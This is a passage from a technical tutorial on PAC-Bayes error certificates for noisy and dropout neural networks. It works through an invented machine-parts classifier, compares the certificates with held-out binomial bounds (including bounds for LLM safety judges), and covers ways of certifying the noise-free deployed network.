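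### The same network with a prior at the original checkpoint

Suppose the engineers had skipped the split, centred P on the original pre-trained weights and used all 10,000 photographs for certification. In our invented example, these weights are at a distance of 2 from the final ones. This is ten times the earlier distance, so the KL divergence is a hundred times larger, at 18,000 nats. Doubling m offsets very little of this increase. With the same 5% error, K is 1.80 and the ceiling is about 88%, much worse than guessing at random between sound and defective.

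Increasing the noise could bring the error bound back to 13.5%, but only if σ were about 0.07, seven times its original value, and the network's error did not rise.

### How the ceiling responds to the settings

Each row below changes one setting of the original example and keeps the measured error at 5%, ‖Δ‖ at 0.2, and both failure probabilities unchanged. The ceilings include the correction for 150,000 draws.

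| Setting | KL in nats | m | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| σ = 0.01, ρ = 0.1, α = 0.5 | 180 | 5,000 | 13.5% |
| σ = 0.005 | 720 | 5,000 | 25.5% |
| σ = 0.02 | 45 | 5,000 | 9.1% |
| ρ = 0 | 200 | 5,000 | 14.1% |
| ρ = 0.5 | 100 | 5,000 | 11.1% |
| α = 0.2 | 180 | 8,000 | 11.4% |
| α = 0.8 | 180 | 2,000 | 20.3% |

In practice, changing σ or the drop rate would also change the numbers held fixed here. Doubling σ to 0.02 lowers the ceiling only if the measured error stays below about 8.6%, and raising the drop rate to 0.5 lowers it only if the measured error stays below about 6.8%.

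The rows for α are the least realistic, because ‖Δ‖ usually changes with α. To match the original ceiling, ‖Δ‖ would have to fall from 0.2 to about 0.12 with α = 0.8, but could rise to about 0.25 with α = 0.2. The engineers can't tell how ‖Δ‖ will change without training the priors.

### The cost of searching

The ln k term for choosing among k listed priors is usually small. The settings that Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues list allow 1,260 combinations but only 210 different priors, because many combinations differ only in how they train the posterior. Choosing among 210 priors adds 5.3 nats, which would raise the ceiling in our example from 13.5% to 13.7%. Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues left this term out of their reported certificates and noted that even 42 million combinations would hardly change them. They had 30,000 certification examples for MNIST. With our 5,000, searching 42 million combinations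 would raise the ceiling to 14.0%.

If the results of earlier trials influence which prior the engineers try next, the certificate must account for every prior on the list, including any they never try. Retraining the prior with a new random seed creates another prior, so if they intend to keep the best of ten seeds, all ten belong on the list.

Dziugaite and Roy tuned the prior's variance by gradient descent, which can stop at any value, so they restricted the final variance to the list 0.1 · e^(−j/100), for j = 1, 2, 3 and so on. They gave the jth value a share of δ proportional to 1/j², so that the shares of the infinite list add up to δ. The variance moved freely during training, and afterwards they rounded it to the neighbouring value on the list that gave the better bound. In our example, σ = 0.01 corresponds to j = 691, which adds 13.6 nats and raises the ceiling to 13.9%. If the engineers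 already have a rough idea of the right width, a short list adds fewer nats.

Searching over σ need not take much computing, either. Dziugaite and colleagues point out that, in their procedure, the training runs that produce the centres of P and Q don't depend on the prior's variance. If the engineers follow this procedure, they only need to recompute the penalty and remeasure the noisy error for each new σ.

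Tuning settings that affect only Q requires no adjustment to δ, but it may require one to δ′. If the engineers estimate the error of fifty posteriors and pick the one with the lowest estimate, they will tend to pick one with lucky random draws. They should either divide δ′ by fifty or, more simply, choose the posterior first and then measure its error again with fresh draws.

### Common errors

**Tuning σ or ρ on the certification data without adding a penalty for the choice.** A typical sign is an oddly precise value, such as σ = 0.0137, with no list of k candidates and no ln k in the penalty. If the engineers chose from a list fixed beforehand, they can add the missing ln k, which would raise the ceiling to only 13.7% even with 1,000 candidates. Without such a list, they can round the value to a standard grid like Dziugaite and Roy's, provided they did not choose the grid to suit the result.

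**Including the prior's data in the empirical error.** Suppose the noisy network gets 1% of the prior photographs and 5% of the certification photographs wrong. Averaging the error over all 10,000 photographs gives 3%, and dividing the penalty by 10,000 gives a ceiling of 7.8% instead of 13.5%. An auditor can spot this mistake when a report describes a learned prior but sets m to the total number of labelled examples. Computing the error separately on each half will usually show a gap.

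Reporting bounded cross-entropy as if it were error is a mistake, because it can be very small for a bad classifier. If a network gives both labels a probability of 0.5 on every photograph, its bounded cross-entropy is only 0.06, although its guesses are no better than chance. For the 15-layer CIFAR-10 network that Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues trained with the quadratic objective, the cross-entropy ceiling was 7.6% and the error ceiling was 18.1%. Anyone who mistook 7.6% for the error ceiling would have seen that the test error, 14.6%, exceeded it. Another sign of this mistake is a ceiling that changes with p_min while the predicted labels stay the same.

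A cross-entropy ceiling implies a ceiling on the error rate, because a wrong prediction means the correct label had a probability of at most 0.5. But with p_min = 0.00001, the error ceiling is 16.6 times the cross-entropy ceiling, so a cross-entropy ceiling of 2% guarantees only that the error rate is at most 33%.

A report that **omits the sampling correction** gives δ but no δ′ and no number of draws, or it quotes an error from a single pass through the data. The omission lowers our ceiling by only 0.2 percentage points with 150,000 draws, but by more than three points with 1,000.

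It is easy to switch on dropout for the measurement but forget the Gaussian noise, which means measuring the wrong network. The engineers can check for this by multiplying σ by ten and measuring again. If the error stays exactly the same, the code is not adding the noise.

Overlooking the rescaling of surviving weights causes a similar mismatch. If the code rescales them before adding the noise, the penalty in our example is 222 nats instead of 180, and the correct ceiling is 14.7%.

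## Published certificates and the held-out alternative

The 13.5% ceiling for the machine-parts network came from invented error rates and distances. The closest experiment on real data is by Hayou and colleagues, who also learned the prior from part of the data and used both random zeros and Gaussian noise on the weights.

### Random masks on three image datasets

Hayou and colleagues wanted sparse networks, in which most weights are zero. They used a fully connected network on MNIST, a small convolutional network on Fashion-MNIST, and ResNet-20, a 20-layer convolutional network, on CIFAR-10. The prior fraction α was 0.4 or 0.8, and the share of weights removed ranged from none to 99%. Training had three stages:

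1. **An ordinary network.** They trained it without noise on the prior data, for 30 to 120 passes depending on the dataset.
2. **The prior.** They removed the smallest weights until the network reached the chosen sparsity. They then made the mask slightly random, added Gaussian noise to the surviving weights and trained the noisy network further on the same data.
3. **The posterior.** Starting from the prior, they trained on all the data by minimising a PAC-Bayes bound. For CIFAR-10, the certification sample was 30,000 images when α was 0.4 and 10,000 when it was 0.8.

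They chose the noise width from a finite list, to keep the bound down, and a union bound over the list cost almost nothing.

Hayou and colleagues used a mask that was much less random than in ordinary dropout. With their settings, a network with a million weights, 90% of them removed, would typically lose only about 90 of its 100,000 remaining weights in each draw and regain about 90 of the removed ones. Dropout at a rate of 0.1 would remove about 10,000 of the remaining weights. With no pruning, the mask is deterministic, leaving only the Gaussian noise. Hayou and colleagues tuned the mask's randomness and found that nearly deterministic masks gave the lowest bounds. Their certificates are therefore good evidence for Gaussian noise on a sparse network but weak evidence for dropout at the rates engineers normally use.

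The results appear in plots rather than tables, on axes marked from 2% to 6% for MNIST, 8% to 18% for Fashion-MNIST and 20% to 60% for CIFAR-10. For a wide range of sparsity levels, both the posterior's test error and the upper bound on its error were within a few percentage points of the test error of SNIP, a standard pruning method that produces a network without noise. The gap grew as more weights were removed. Raising α from 0.4 to 0.8 lowered the bound and the test errors of the prior and the posterior.

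Pruning may help certification because it makes a network less sensitive to noise. When Hayou and colleagues added Gaussian noise to the weights of ResNet-20, the version with 90% of its weights removed tended to lose less accuracy than the full network. A less sensitive network can tolerate wider noise at the same error, and wider noise shrinks the divergence.

Even so, they report that noisy networks "consistently under-perform their deterministic counterparts". The divergence penalty is partly responsible. In an MNIST experiment, giving it less weight in training lowered the noisy network's test error but raised the true upper bound on that error. They also suggest revisiting the assumption that the noise on each weight is independent, since pruning one weight can change how much another matters.

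In their CIFAR-10 runs, the ceiling rose almost in a straight line with the posterior's test error, which suggests that the divergence was usually small. Most of the ceiling came from the error itself, and Q stayed close to the prior. (The poster *Stochastic Pruning*, from a NeurIPS workshop, presents the same work, so it is not a second piece of evidence.)

### Certificates with Gaussian noise alone

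Most published certificates for image classifiers use Gaussian noise without any random zeros. Langford and Caruana computed the first ones for neural networks in 2001. Dziugaite and Roy revived the approach in 2017 with networks that had many more weights than training examples. They centred the prior on the random starting weights and sorted MNIST digits into two classes, 0–4 and 5–9. Later work mostly learned the prior from data, and the ceilings fell:

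| Experiment | Prior | Test error of the noisy network | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dziugaite and Roy, MNIST in two classes | Random weights | 3.4% | 16.1% |
| Dziugaite and colleagues, MNIST | 70% of the data | 2.2% | 3.1% |
| Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues, MNIST | 50% of the data | 1.04% | 1.55% |
| Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues, CIFAR-10, 15 layers | 70% of the data | 14.6% | 18.1% |

Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues attribute part of their improvement to training objectives that stay close to the exact bound when errors are low. But they also got better results with Dziugaite and Roy's older objective than it had given in 2017, so the training procedure must have mattered too.

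In *Progress in Self-Certified Neural Networks*, Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues used dropout only to train the prior's centre, with a drop rate of 0.01. The noise in P and Q was purely Gaussian, with an initial width of 0.005. The noisy networks had about the same test error as ordinary ones, unlike in Hayou and colleagues' experiments. But Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues used small, non-image datasets and narrow noise, so the two findings don't necessarily conflict.

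Since 2021, progress has come from better training objectives and larger scale. García-Pérez and colleagues developed better objectives for priors that use no data. They report the first non-vacuous bounds for neural networks on CIFAR-10, but these are the first only if learned priors are excluded, since the 2021 certificates already covered that dataset. The localised-prior method from NeurIPS 2025 extends certification to ImageNet, if its certificates are valid.

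García-Pérez and colleagues left out learned priors, which they liken to a train–test split, because on CIFAR-10 the posteriors hardly differ from such priors and perform no better. The same doubt applies to the MNIST result in the table, an error bound of 1.55% computed with 30,000 certification images. If a network trained on the other half of the data got no more than about 1.4% of those images wrong, an ordinary held-out test would give as low a bound.

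### The MAGDrop certificates

*Provable Generalization Bounds for Deep Neural Networks with Momentum-Adaptive Gradient Dropout* (Safder, November 2025) combines adaptive dropout with a PAC-Bayes bound. Its method, MAGDrop, adjusts the drop rate during training according to the size and steadiness of the gradients. Safder reported a bound of 0.901 on CIFAR-10, compared with 1.272 for standard dropout, and called this a 29.2% improvement.

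These figures use measurements from trained networks, but neither is a certificate. CIFAR-10 has ten equally common classes, so random guessing has an error rate of 0.9 and both bounds are vacuous. The formula is also invalid because it gives a finite value for the divergence between a Gaussian prior and a network trained with dropout. That divergence is infinite whether dropout is on at prediction time or off, as in Safder's code.

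The improvement comes almost entirely from one term, which grows exponentially with the square root of the drop rate. With the printed values, this term contributes about 0.66 to the bound for standard dropout and 0.30 for MAGDrop, whose average drop rate was 2.6% instead of 30%. With no dropout, it would contribute about 0.21. The comparison therefore shows only that the formula gives lower bounds for lower drop rates. MAGDrop's test accuracy was 92.0%, slightly below the 92.8% of standard dropout, with one run of each.

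The revised version by Safder and Kim contains valid certificates on real data. One is the 18.8% ceiling, which holds at 90% confidence for a 13-layer network with Gaussian noise in 50 random directions of the last layer. A similar experiment with ResNet-20 gave 20.0%. For comparison, the paper lists ceilings that Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues obtained for another 13-layer network. These were at best 21.3% with half the data used for the prior, and 17.6% with 70%. Their certificates put noise on every layer and hold with higher confidence, so these numbers don't show which method is better.

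The certificate was worse when Q could move in more directions. With 10 directions, the divergence was 1.3 nats and the ceiling was 18.3%. With 200, they were 86 nats and 20.5%. With 50 directions, the network at the centre of Q had a test error of about 17.7%. If the network at the centre of P was about as good, an ordinary test on the same 25,000 images would have given a ceiling of about 18% without any noise.

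### The held-out bound

To compute a *held-out bound*, the engineers fix a network before looking at m labelled examples and count its errors, k. Suppose that its true error rate is q. Each example is then an independent coin flip that comes up "wrong" with probability q, so the probability of k or fewer errors is

B(k, m, q) = Σᵢ₌₀ᵏ C(m, i) · qⁱ · (1 − q)^(m−i)

where C(m, i) is the number of ways to choose i examples out of m. This probability falls as q rises. The ceiling is the largest q for which it is at least δ. If the true error rate were above the ceiling, the chance of seeing so few errors would be less than δ, so the method gives a ceiling that is too low in at most a fraction δ of samples.

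This is the *binomial tail bound*. Foong, Bruinsma and colleagues (2021), in *How Tight Can PAC-Bayes be in the Small Data Regime?*, describe it as tight among held-out bounds when the loss is 0 or 1. Many papers use a slightly looser version, the *Chernoff bound*, which also covers losses between 0 and 1:

kl(r, R) ≤ ln(1/δ) / m

Here r is the network's error on the held-out examples and R is its true error. The left side has the same form as in the PAC-Bayes bound, but the right side no longer contains KL(Q,P) or ln(2√m). The bound doesn't require noise in the network or depend on its number of weights.

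Suppose the machine-parts engineers stop after fine-tuning on the first 5,000 photographs. Tested with dropout off, that network gets 6% of the other 5,000 wrong. With δ = 0.05, the Chernoff ceiling is 6.9% and the binomial one is 6.6%. The PAC-Bayes ceiling was 13.5%, even though the noisy network had trained on all 10,000 photographs and got 5% of the same 5,000 wrong.

### What the posterior must gain

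PAC-Bayes gives a lower ceiling than the Chernoff bound only if the extra training reduces the error enough to offset the divergence it causes. The table shows the largest KL(Q,P) at which the PAC-Bayes ceiling still matches the Chernoff ceiling of 6.9%, using the same m = 5,000, δ = 0.05 and correction for 150,000 random draws.

| Noisy network's measured error | Largest KL divergence allowed |
|---|---|
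| 5% | 4 nats |
| 4% | 25 nats |
| 3% | 59 nats |
| 2% | 110 nats |
| 1% | 189 nats |

With the example's divergence of 180 nats, the noisy network's error would have to be about 1.1%, so training on the second half of the photographs would need to remove more than four-fifths of the first network's errors. Even with zero divergence, the error would have to fall from 6% to about 5.3%, because of the ln(2√m) term and the sampling correction.

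A held-out test also doesn't have to use half the data. The engineers could fine-tune on 9,000 photographs and test on 1,000. If the network got 5% of those wrong, the binomial ceiling would be 6.3%. This split is a stronger alternative to the PAC-Bayes certificate than an even split, because the network has nearly as much training data as Q.

PAC-Bayes lets the engineers tune Q without a correction, but that advantage is small here. If they test 100 networks on the 5,000 held-out photographs and keep the best, they must replace δ with δ/100. For a best error of 6%, this raises the Chernoff upper bound from 6.9% to 7.4%.

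A bigger difficulty is that after a held-out test, engineers often retrain the network on all the data, including the test photographs. The new network is probably better, but the held-out bound doesn't cover it. A PAC-Bayes certificate does cover a posterior trained on all the data, so its supporters emphasise cases where setting examples aside for testing seriously harms training.

Hayou and colleagues report that, on CIFAR-10 with α = 0.4 and 97.5% of the weights removed, the posterior's test error was 10% lower than the prior's, and the PAC-Bayes bound on the posterior's error was also below the prior's test error. They conclude that any held-out bound on the prior would have been worse than this PAC-Bayes bound.

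The arithmetic makes this plausible. With 30,000 certification images, a fall in error from, say, 45% to 35% would offset a divergence of about 610 nats. Large improvements at high error rates offset much more divergence than the improvement of one percentage point in the machine-parts example.

But the comparison is with the noisy prior, which nobody would choose for a held-out test. A fairer comparison would be with a pruned network without noise, trained on the same 40% of the images. The held-out bound for that network would be only about half a percentage point above its error on the remaining 30,000 images. Hayou and colleagues do not plot that error, and they found that noisy networks generally do worse than deterministic ones. Their result shows that a posterior can reduce error by more than its divergence from the prior adds to the bound, but it does not show that the bound beats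 the best available held-out test.

### Very small datasets

The case for PAC-Bayes should be strongest when labelled examples are so scarce that withholding any of them makes the trained network worse. Foong and colleagues studied datasets of about 30 to 60 examples, in theory and in experiments.

They studied a general PAC-Bayes theorem that includes the binary-kl bound and Catoni's bounds as special cases. They proved that no bound from this theorem can, on average, be lower than the binary-kl bound without its ln(2√m) term. When Q equals P, this limit is exactly the Chernoff held-out bound, so the usual proof technique cannot produce a PAC-Bayes bound that matches the binomial one in that case. Whether the ln(2√m) term can be removed has been an open question since 2002.

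The term hardly matters with 5,000 examples but is important with 30. If a fixed network gets 3 of 30 held-out examples wrong and δ = 0.05, the binomial upper bound on its error is 23.9% and the Chernoff upper bound is 28.2%. The standard PAC-Bayes bound with the same error and zero divergence is 36.1%.

In their experiments, Foong and colleagues generated classification tasks with one-dimensional inputs. They used meta-learning, which trains a learning method across many tasks, to find the priors, posteriors and forms of bound that gave the lowest ceilings on error. PAC-Bayes was competitive with the Chernoff bound, but the binomial bound still gave better guarantees. The tasks were very simple, but the conditions were unusually favourable to PAC-Bayes, since engineers normally have only one dataset and can't optimise the prior across thousands of similar ones.

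Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion on four real datasets, among them Spambase, a collection of 4,601 emails. They removed up to 98% of the examples at random and compared two procedures. One trained a noisy network on all the remaining data and certified it with PAC-Bayes. The other trained an ordinary network on 90% of that data and tested it on the other 10%. When they removed at least 75% of the examples, PAC-Bayes gave clearly lower ceilings than either held-out bound. On the smallest versions of Spambase and of Bioresponse, a dataset about the biological effects of molecules, the held-out ceilings were between 70% and 80%, while the PAC-Bayes ceilings stayed below 20% for Spambase and 50% for Bioresponse.

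Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues suggest that their findings may differ from those of Foong and colleagues because of the datasets and training methods. The size of the held-out share seems at least as important. The smallest version of Spambase has 92 examples, so a held-out tenth is nine emails, and even with no errors on them, the binomial upper bound on the error rate is 31% at the paper's confidence level. The PAC-Bayes certificate used between 20% and 50% of the data for certification. If an ordinary network trained on 46 emails and got 5 of the other 46 wrong, its binomial bound would be about 23%, close to the PAC-Bayes result. Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues mention similar results with 20% held out, which is still only 18 emails.

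The PAC-Bayes ceiling for Spambase also cannot be below 12.8% with 46 certification emails at the paper's confidence level, even for a perfect classifier with no divergence. It stays below 20% only if Q makes at most one error on those emails. The paper also tries several prior fractions and keeps the one with the best certificate. With four options, this choice should add 1.4 nats to the bound. That adjustment would be negligible with thousands of examples, but here it would raise the lowest possible ceiling to 15.4%.

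### A comparison on safety judges

Lamb, Torr and Rudner (2026) made the most recent comparison in *Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges*, using language models that classify another model's responses as safe or unsafe. They fine-tuned these safety judges with adapters and computed PAC-Bayes ceilings in which the length of the compressed adapter file determines the penalty. Both their certificates and the held-out bounds apply to a single judge without noise, so this comparison is more direct than the ones for image classifiers.

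They varied the share of training data held out from 0.1% to 50% and compared the resulting Chernoff bounds with PAC-Bayes bounds computed on the full training set. With very small held-out shares, the PAC-Bayes bounds were tighter on all four datasets, by up to 27 percentage points on Egida (792 training examples) and 24 points on OpenAI Moderation (1,344 examples). The held-out bounds became tighter at a share of about 10% on these two datasets and about 1% on Aegis (28,984 examples). On BeaverTails (about 300,000 examples), the two bounds stayed within three points of each other.

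The crossover came at about 79 held-out examples for Egida, 134 for OpenAI Moderation and 290 for Aegis. The largest advantages of PAC-Bayes are less impressive than they look, because 0.1% of Egida is a single example, which is too few to support a safety guarantee. In practice, the choice depends on whether a company can set aside about a hundred labelled examples.

The held-out bound also has the advantage of not restricting how the judge is trained. Lamb and colleagues had to use extremely small adapters to get useful PAC-Bayes ceilings. Standard adapters usually made fewer errors, but their PAC-Bayes ceilings were always 100%. A held-out test can certify those better judges. The table uses the published test errors for the 0.6-billion-parameter version of Qwen3Guard, a safety model. The last column is calculated using the Chernoff bound with δ = 0.05, assuming that a standard adapter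 trained on 90% of the data would have the published error on the remaining 10%.

| Dataset | Smallest adapter: test error | PAC-Bayes ceiling | Standard adapter: test error | Held-out ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Egida | 16.8% | 36.7% | 8.7% | 18.5% |
| OpenAI Moderation | 15.8% | 25.8% | 11.6% | 19.5% |
| Aegis | 17.7% | 18.6% | 11.8% | 13.3% |
| BeaverTails | 16.8% | 17.4% | 14.6% | 15.1% |

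The assumption slightly favours the held-out test, because Lamb and colleagues picked the standard adapters with the lowest test errors. But on Egida, training on a tenth less data would have to raise the error from 8.7% to about 24% for PAC-Bayes to give the tighter upper bound on the error.

Lamb and colleagues also defend PAC-Bayes on the grounds that a held-out bound, which depends only on the number of examples and errors, cannot show why a judge generalises. In their certificates, shorter adapter files go with tighter guarantees, largely regardless of the size of the underlying model. This is a reasonable argument for researchers who study generalisation, but a customer who only wants a reliable limit on the error rate has less reason to accept a higher ceiling in return for that insight.

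Choosing a judge by its certificate can also lead to more errors. Lamb and colleagues selected among small adapters for Llama Guard 3, another safety model, by either the lowest PAC-Bayes bound or the lowest error on a held-out 10% of the data. Averaged over the four datasets, the two methods gave similar test errors, 21.7% using the bound and 20.9% using held-out data. But on Egida, the adapter with the lowest bound had a test error of 20.4%, while the one chosen on held-out data had an error of 16.8%, even though it was trained on less data.

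## From the noisy network to the deployed one

The 13.5% ceiling for the machine-parts network applies to a classifier that draws fresh noise for every photograph. Most companies switch dropout off before deploying a network, and nobody would want to keep the Gaussian noise the engineers added for the certificate. The customer therefore uses a different classifier from the one the guarantee covers.

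The certificate alone does not limit the error of the deployed network, which runs with dropout off. Q gives that network's exact weight vector zero probability, so all its predictions could be wrong without changing the Gibbs risk. Suppose 100 units in one layer always output 1, and a later unit adds them up and reverses the final answer if the total exceeds 99.5. At a drop rate of 0.1, all 100 units are kept in only about 1 pass in 38,000, so the noisy network almost never reverses its answer. With dropout off and no rescaling of the weights, the total is always 100, so the deployed network always reverses its answer. If the noisy network has an error rate of 5%, the deployed network's error rate is about 95%.

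Training is unlikely to produce such a trap. Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues measured the test errors of their networks with Gaussian noise on, with it off, and with a majority vote over 100 noisy draws. These are the results for their quadratic objective:

| Network and prior | Noise on | Noise off | Vote of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, fully connected, random prior centre | 9.2% | 5.6% | 5.7% |
| MNIST, convolutional, random prior centre | 5.1% | 2.6% | 2.6% |
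| MNIST, convolutional, learned prior | 1.04% | 1.05% | 1.04% |
| CIFAR-10, 15 layers, learned prior | 14.6% | 14.7% | 14.5% |

Switching the noise off either helped a lot or made almost no difference. These measurements cover only particular networks, so they don't provide the guarantee the customer asked for.

The simplest solution is to deploy the noisy network. The certificate then applies unchanged, but the first two rows show how much this can reduce accuracy. The answers also vary between runs. The engineers can reduce this variation by generating the noise from a hash of each image file, so that the same file always gets the same answer, although a second photograph of the same part could still get a different one.

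### Averaging and voting

Averaging the predicted probabilities over several noisy passes, as MC dropout does, preserves the certificate for some losses, such as the Brier score. For two classes, this score is the squared difference between the predicted probability of a defect and the true label, which is 1 for a defect and 0 otherwise. Squaring is convex, so by Jensen's inequality the score of the averaged prediction is never higher than the average score of the individual predictions. This holds for every photograph and any number of passes, so an upper bound on the noisy network's Brier score also applies to the averaged predictions.

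The engineers have to compute that ceiling separately, because the 13.5% limit applies to the error rate. If the noisy network's Brier score on the certification photographs is 0.04, the same penalty as before gives a ceiling of about 0.117. Capped cross-entropy can't be used here because it flattens at the cap and so isn't convex. Mixing each probability with a small constant before taking the logarithm keeps cross-entropy both bounded and convex.

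The error rate is not convex either. If the averaged prediction is wrong, the right label has a probability of at most 0.5, so the Brier score is at least 0.25. The error rate is therefore at most four times the Brier score. Here that gives a bound of 47%, which looks too loose to be useful.

A majority vote gives a better limit. The vote is wrong only if at least half the draws are wrong, so its error rate is at most twice the Gibbs risk, or 27% in our example. It reaches 27% if half the draws are wrong on 27% of photographs and none are wrong on the rest. In the measurements above, voting never did noticeably worse than a single draw.

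Other bounds on majority votes also use the variance of the Gibbs classifier's error. In one version, the vote's error rate is at most four times the probability that two independent draws are both wrong. This helps if the draws make different mistakes, but certifying a pair of draws doubles the KL divergence. In our example, the ceiling would be about 28% even if no pair of draws failed together on the certification photographs, so the simpler bound is better. *On Margins and Generalisation for Voting Classifiers* (Biggs, Zantedeschi and Guedj, 2022) proves bounds that account for how decisively a vote among a finite set of classifiers is won.

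Averaging the *weights* over Q would give a single network, the mean of Q. If the code rescales surviving weights during training, this is the network with dropout switched off. Otherwise, it is that network with its dropout-affected weights multiplied by 0.9. Jensen's inequality would extend the bound to the averaged network if the loss were convex in the weights, but the loss of a deep network is not.

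Lemire Paquin, Chaib-Draa and Giguère (2026), in *Smoothness-Based Derandomization of PAC-Bayes Bounds*, work out exactly how much moving to the mean weights widens the gap between loss on new data and loss on the sample. Suppose the network at the mean has a loss two points lower than the noisy network on the sample, but only 1.5 points lower on new data. The gap then widens by 0.5 points. This increase can't be measured directly because it depends on the unknown data distribution, but they prove an upper limit on it that shrinks as the sample grows. The limit depends on how sharply the network's outputs respond to changes in its weights.

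This approach is promising, but it doesn't yet give the engineers a certificate. It needs a smooth loss, so it doesn't apply to the error rate, and the main theorem assumes Gaussian noise without dropout's zeros. The theorem also contains an unspecified constant.

### One draw kept for good

The engineers could instead draw one noisy network and use it for every photograph. The ordinary certificate limits only the average error over draws, so it gives a weak guarantee for any single network. By Markov's inequality, at most half of all draws have a true error rate above 27%. To cover 90% of draws, the limit rises to 135%, which is useless because no error rate can exceed 100%.

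*Disintegrated* PAC-Bayes bounds address this case directly. They hold with probability at least 1 − δ over both the sample and the single draw. Viallard, Germain and colleagues (2021), in *A General Framework for the Practical Disintegration of PAC-Bayesian Bounds*, prove a version that, for a network w drawn from Q and a single prior, becomes

kl(r(w), R(w)) ≤ [D₂(Q,P) + ln(16√m/δ³)] / m

Here D₂ is the Rényi divergence of order 2, the logarithm of the average of (Q(w)/P(w))² over weights drawn from P. For two Gaussians of equal width, it is twice the KL divergence. In our example, the KL divergence is about 180 nats and D₂ is about 360, so the confidence term rises from 7.9 to 16.0. If the drawn network gets 5% of the certification photographs wrong, its ceiling is 17.9%. The engineers can count a fixed network's errors directly, so no sampling correction is necessary.

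An earlier version, from *PAC-Bayes Analysis Beyond the Usual Bounds*, uses ln(Q(w)/P(w)) for the weights drawn and keeps the usual confidence term. In our example, this logarithm averages 180 nats and rarely differs from that by more than 40, so the ceiling would usually be between 12% and 14%.

Viallard and colleagues expect their bound to be looser in theory but find it much easier to minimise during training. The logarithm in the earlier bound depends on the noise in each draw, which makes the training objective unstable. In one CIFAR-10 experiment, training on the earlier bound gave a ceiling of 68.8%, against 30.2% for theirs. Theirs was the tightest disintegrated bound in most of the 24 settings they tried. However, the engineers don't have to train on the bound they report. They can train Q with an ordinary PAC-Bayes objective and then evaluate the earlier bound once, on the network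 they draw.

In the same experiments, the error bounds were lower for single networks than for the noisy classifier, even though the single-draw bound has a larger penalty. On MNIST, one setting gave 1.3% for a single network and 3.6% for the noisy classifier. The noisy classifier's bound was higher because its error was estimated from only 400 draws, which required a large sampling correction. The divergence in this setting was also below 0.001 nats, so the posterior had hardly moved from a prior trained on half the data, and the result is close to an ordinary held-out test.

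A disintegrated bound also restricts the engineers' choices, because it applies to one draw from one Q, and the procedure that turns the sample into Q must be fixed in advance. They may compare fifty posteriors and choose one before drawing, if that comparison is part of the fixed procedure. If they draw fifty networks and keep the best, they must divide δ by fifty, which adds 3.9 nats to the earlier bound and 11.7 to Viallard and colleagues' version, where δ is cubed.

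A network drawn from Q still differs from the one with dropout switched off, because about a tenth of its units are permanently missing. To avoid this, the engineers can use dropout only for training and set the drop rate to 0 in both P and Q before they look at the certification photographs. Each draw is then the network with dropout switched off, plus slight Gaussian noise on its weights. The KL divergence rises to 200 nats, and the earlier disintegrated bound gives a typical ceiling of 13.8% if the drawn network gets 5% of the sample wrong. This comes very close to certifying the network the company wants to deploy, with almost no added drawback.

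### Margins

One can remove the noise completely by showing that it rarely changes the network's answer. With two classes, the network outputs a score whose sign gives the label, and the *margin* is how far the score lies on the correct side of zero. A photograph with a large margin keeps its label even if noise shifts the score a little.

Biggs and Guedj (2021), in *On Margins and Derandomisation in PAC-Bayes*, turn this idea into a general bound. Fix a margin γ, and let r_γ be the share of certification photographs that the noise-free network gets wrong or gets right by less than γ. Let ε be a limit on the probability that noise shifts the margin by more than γ/2. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ,

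kl(r_γ + ε, R − ε) ≤ [κ + ln(2√m/δ)] / m

where R is the noise-free network's true error rate and κ is the smallest KL divergence from P of any noise distribution that meets the ε condition. Compared with the ordinary bound, r_γ counts narrow successes as errors, and ε raises the ceiling twice. If r_γ is 8%, ε is 1% and κ is 180 nats, the machine-parts ceiling is 19.8%.

The value of ε is hard to prove because the condition must hold for every possible photograph, not just those in the sample. If the noise gives the score a Gaussian-like spread with standard deviation s around the noise-free score, ε is at most exp(−γ²/(8s²)). For ε to be 1%, γ must be about six times s. Few photographs may have margins that large when dropout removes a tenth of the units.

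The method works best for linear classifiers, for which Gaussian noise on the weights gives exactly this kind of spread. Suppose the inputs have length at most R₀, the weight vector has length at most 1, and the classifier labels every certification example correctly with a margin of at least γ. Biggs and Guedj's bound is then [8(R₀/γ)² ln m + ln(1/δ)]/m. With 5,000 examples and δ = 0.05, this is 5.5% if R₀ = 2γ, but 34% if R₀ = 5γ. Engineers who fine-tune only the last layer, on features learned from other data, could use this bound.

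In deep networks, small changes in early layers can greatly change the output, so it is much harder to guarantee the noise-free score. Biggs and Guedj also allow *partial derandomisation*, which removes the noise from some layers and keeps it in others. This makes a bound possible in more cases, but the classifier is still random.

### Disagreement with a certified network

All these methods try to derive the deployed network's error from the mathematics of the noise. In *Bound to Disagree*, Bazinet, Zantedeschi and Germain (2026) instead measure how much the two networks differ. They take a *surrogate* that already has a certificate and count how often the deployed network, which they call the *target*, gives a different label.

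If the target is wrong on a photograph, either the surrogate is also wrong or the two disagree. The target's error rate is therefore at most the surrogate's error rate plus the rate of disagreement. Counting disagreements doesn't require knowing the right answer, so unlabelled photographs are enough. They must come from the same distribution, and neither network can have been trained on them, since the two networks could agree more often on photographs used to train both.

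For the machine-parts network, the surrogate is the noisy network with its 13.5% ceiling, and the target is the same network with all noise off. The engineers collect 5,000 new photographs and run both networks on each, with fresh noise every time. The comparisons are then independent and have the same probability of disagreement, so the binomial tail bound applies. If the labels differ on 100 photographs, or 2%, the true disagreement rate is at most 2.5% with 99% confidence. The noise-free network's ceiling is therefore 13.5% + 2.5% = 16%. The failure probabilities also add, so the overall confidence falls from 94% to 93%.

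A smaller set would do almost as well. With 20 disagreements in 1,000 photographs, the ceiling would be about 16.8%. Bazinet and colleagues tested sets of 108 to 10,800 images in an MNIST experiment and found little improvement beyond about 1,000.

The target can have any architecture and any training method. Bazinet and colleagues tested ordinary networks on MNIST and CIFAR-10, with several kinds of surrogate. The MNIST targets are especially relevant here because they were candidates trained with drop rates of 0.2 or 0.5. The table shows the ceilings on the target's error rate, at 99% confidence:

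| Surrogate | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Network trained on a random subset, with a held-out bound | 1.8% | 17.4% |
| Compressed network | 3.5% | 35.1% |
| Pick-To-Learn, which trains on a few selected examples | 3.9% | 57.1% |
| Network with Gaussian noise, with a PAC-Bayes bound | 4.8% | 28.1% |
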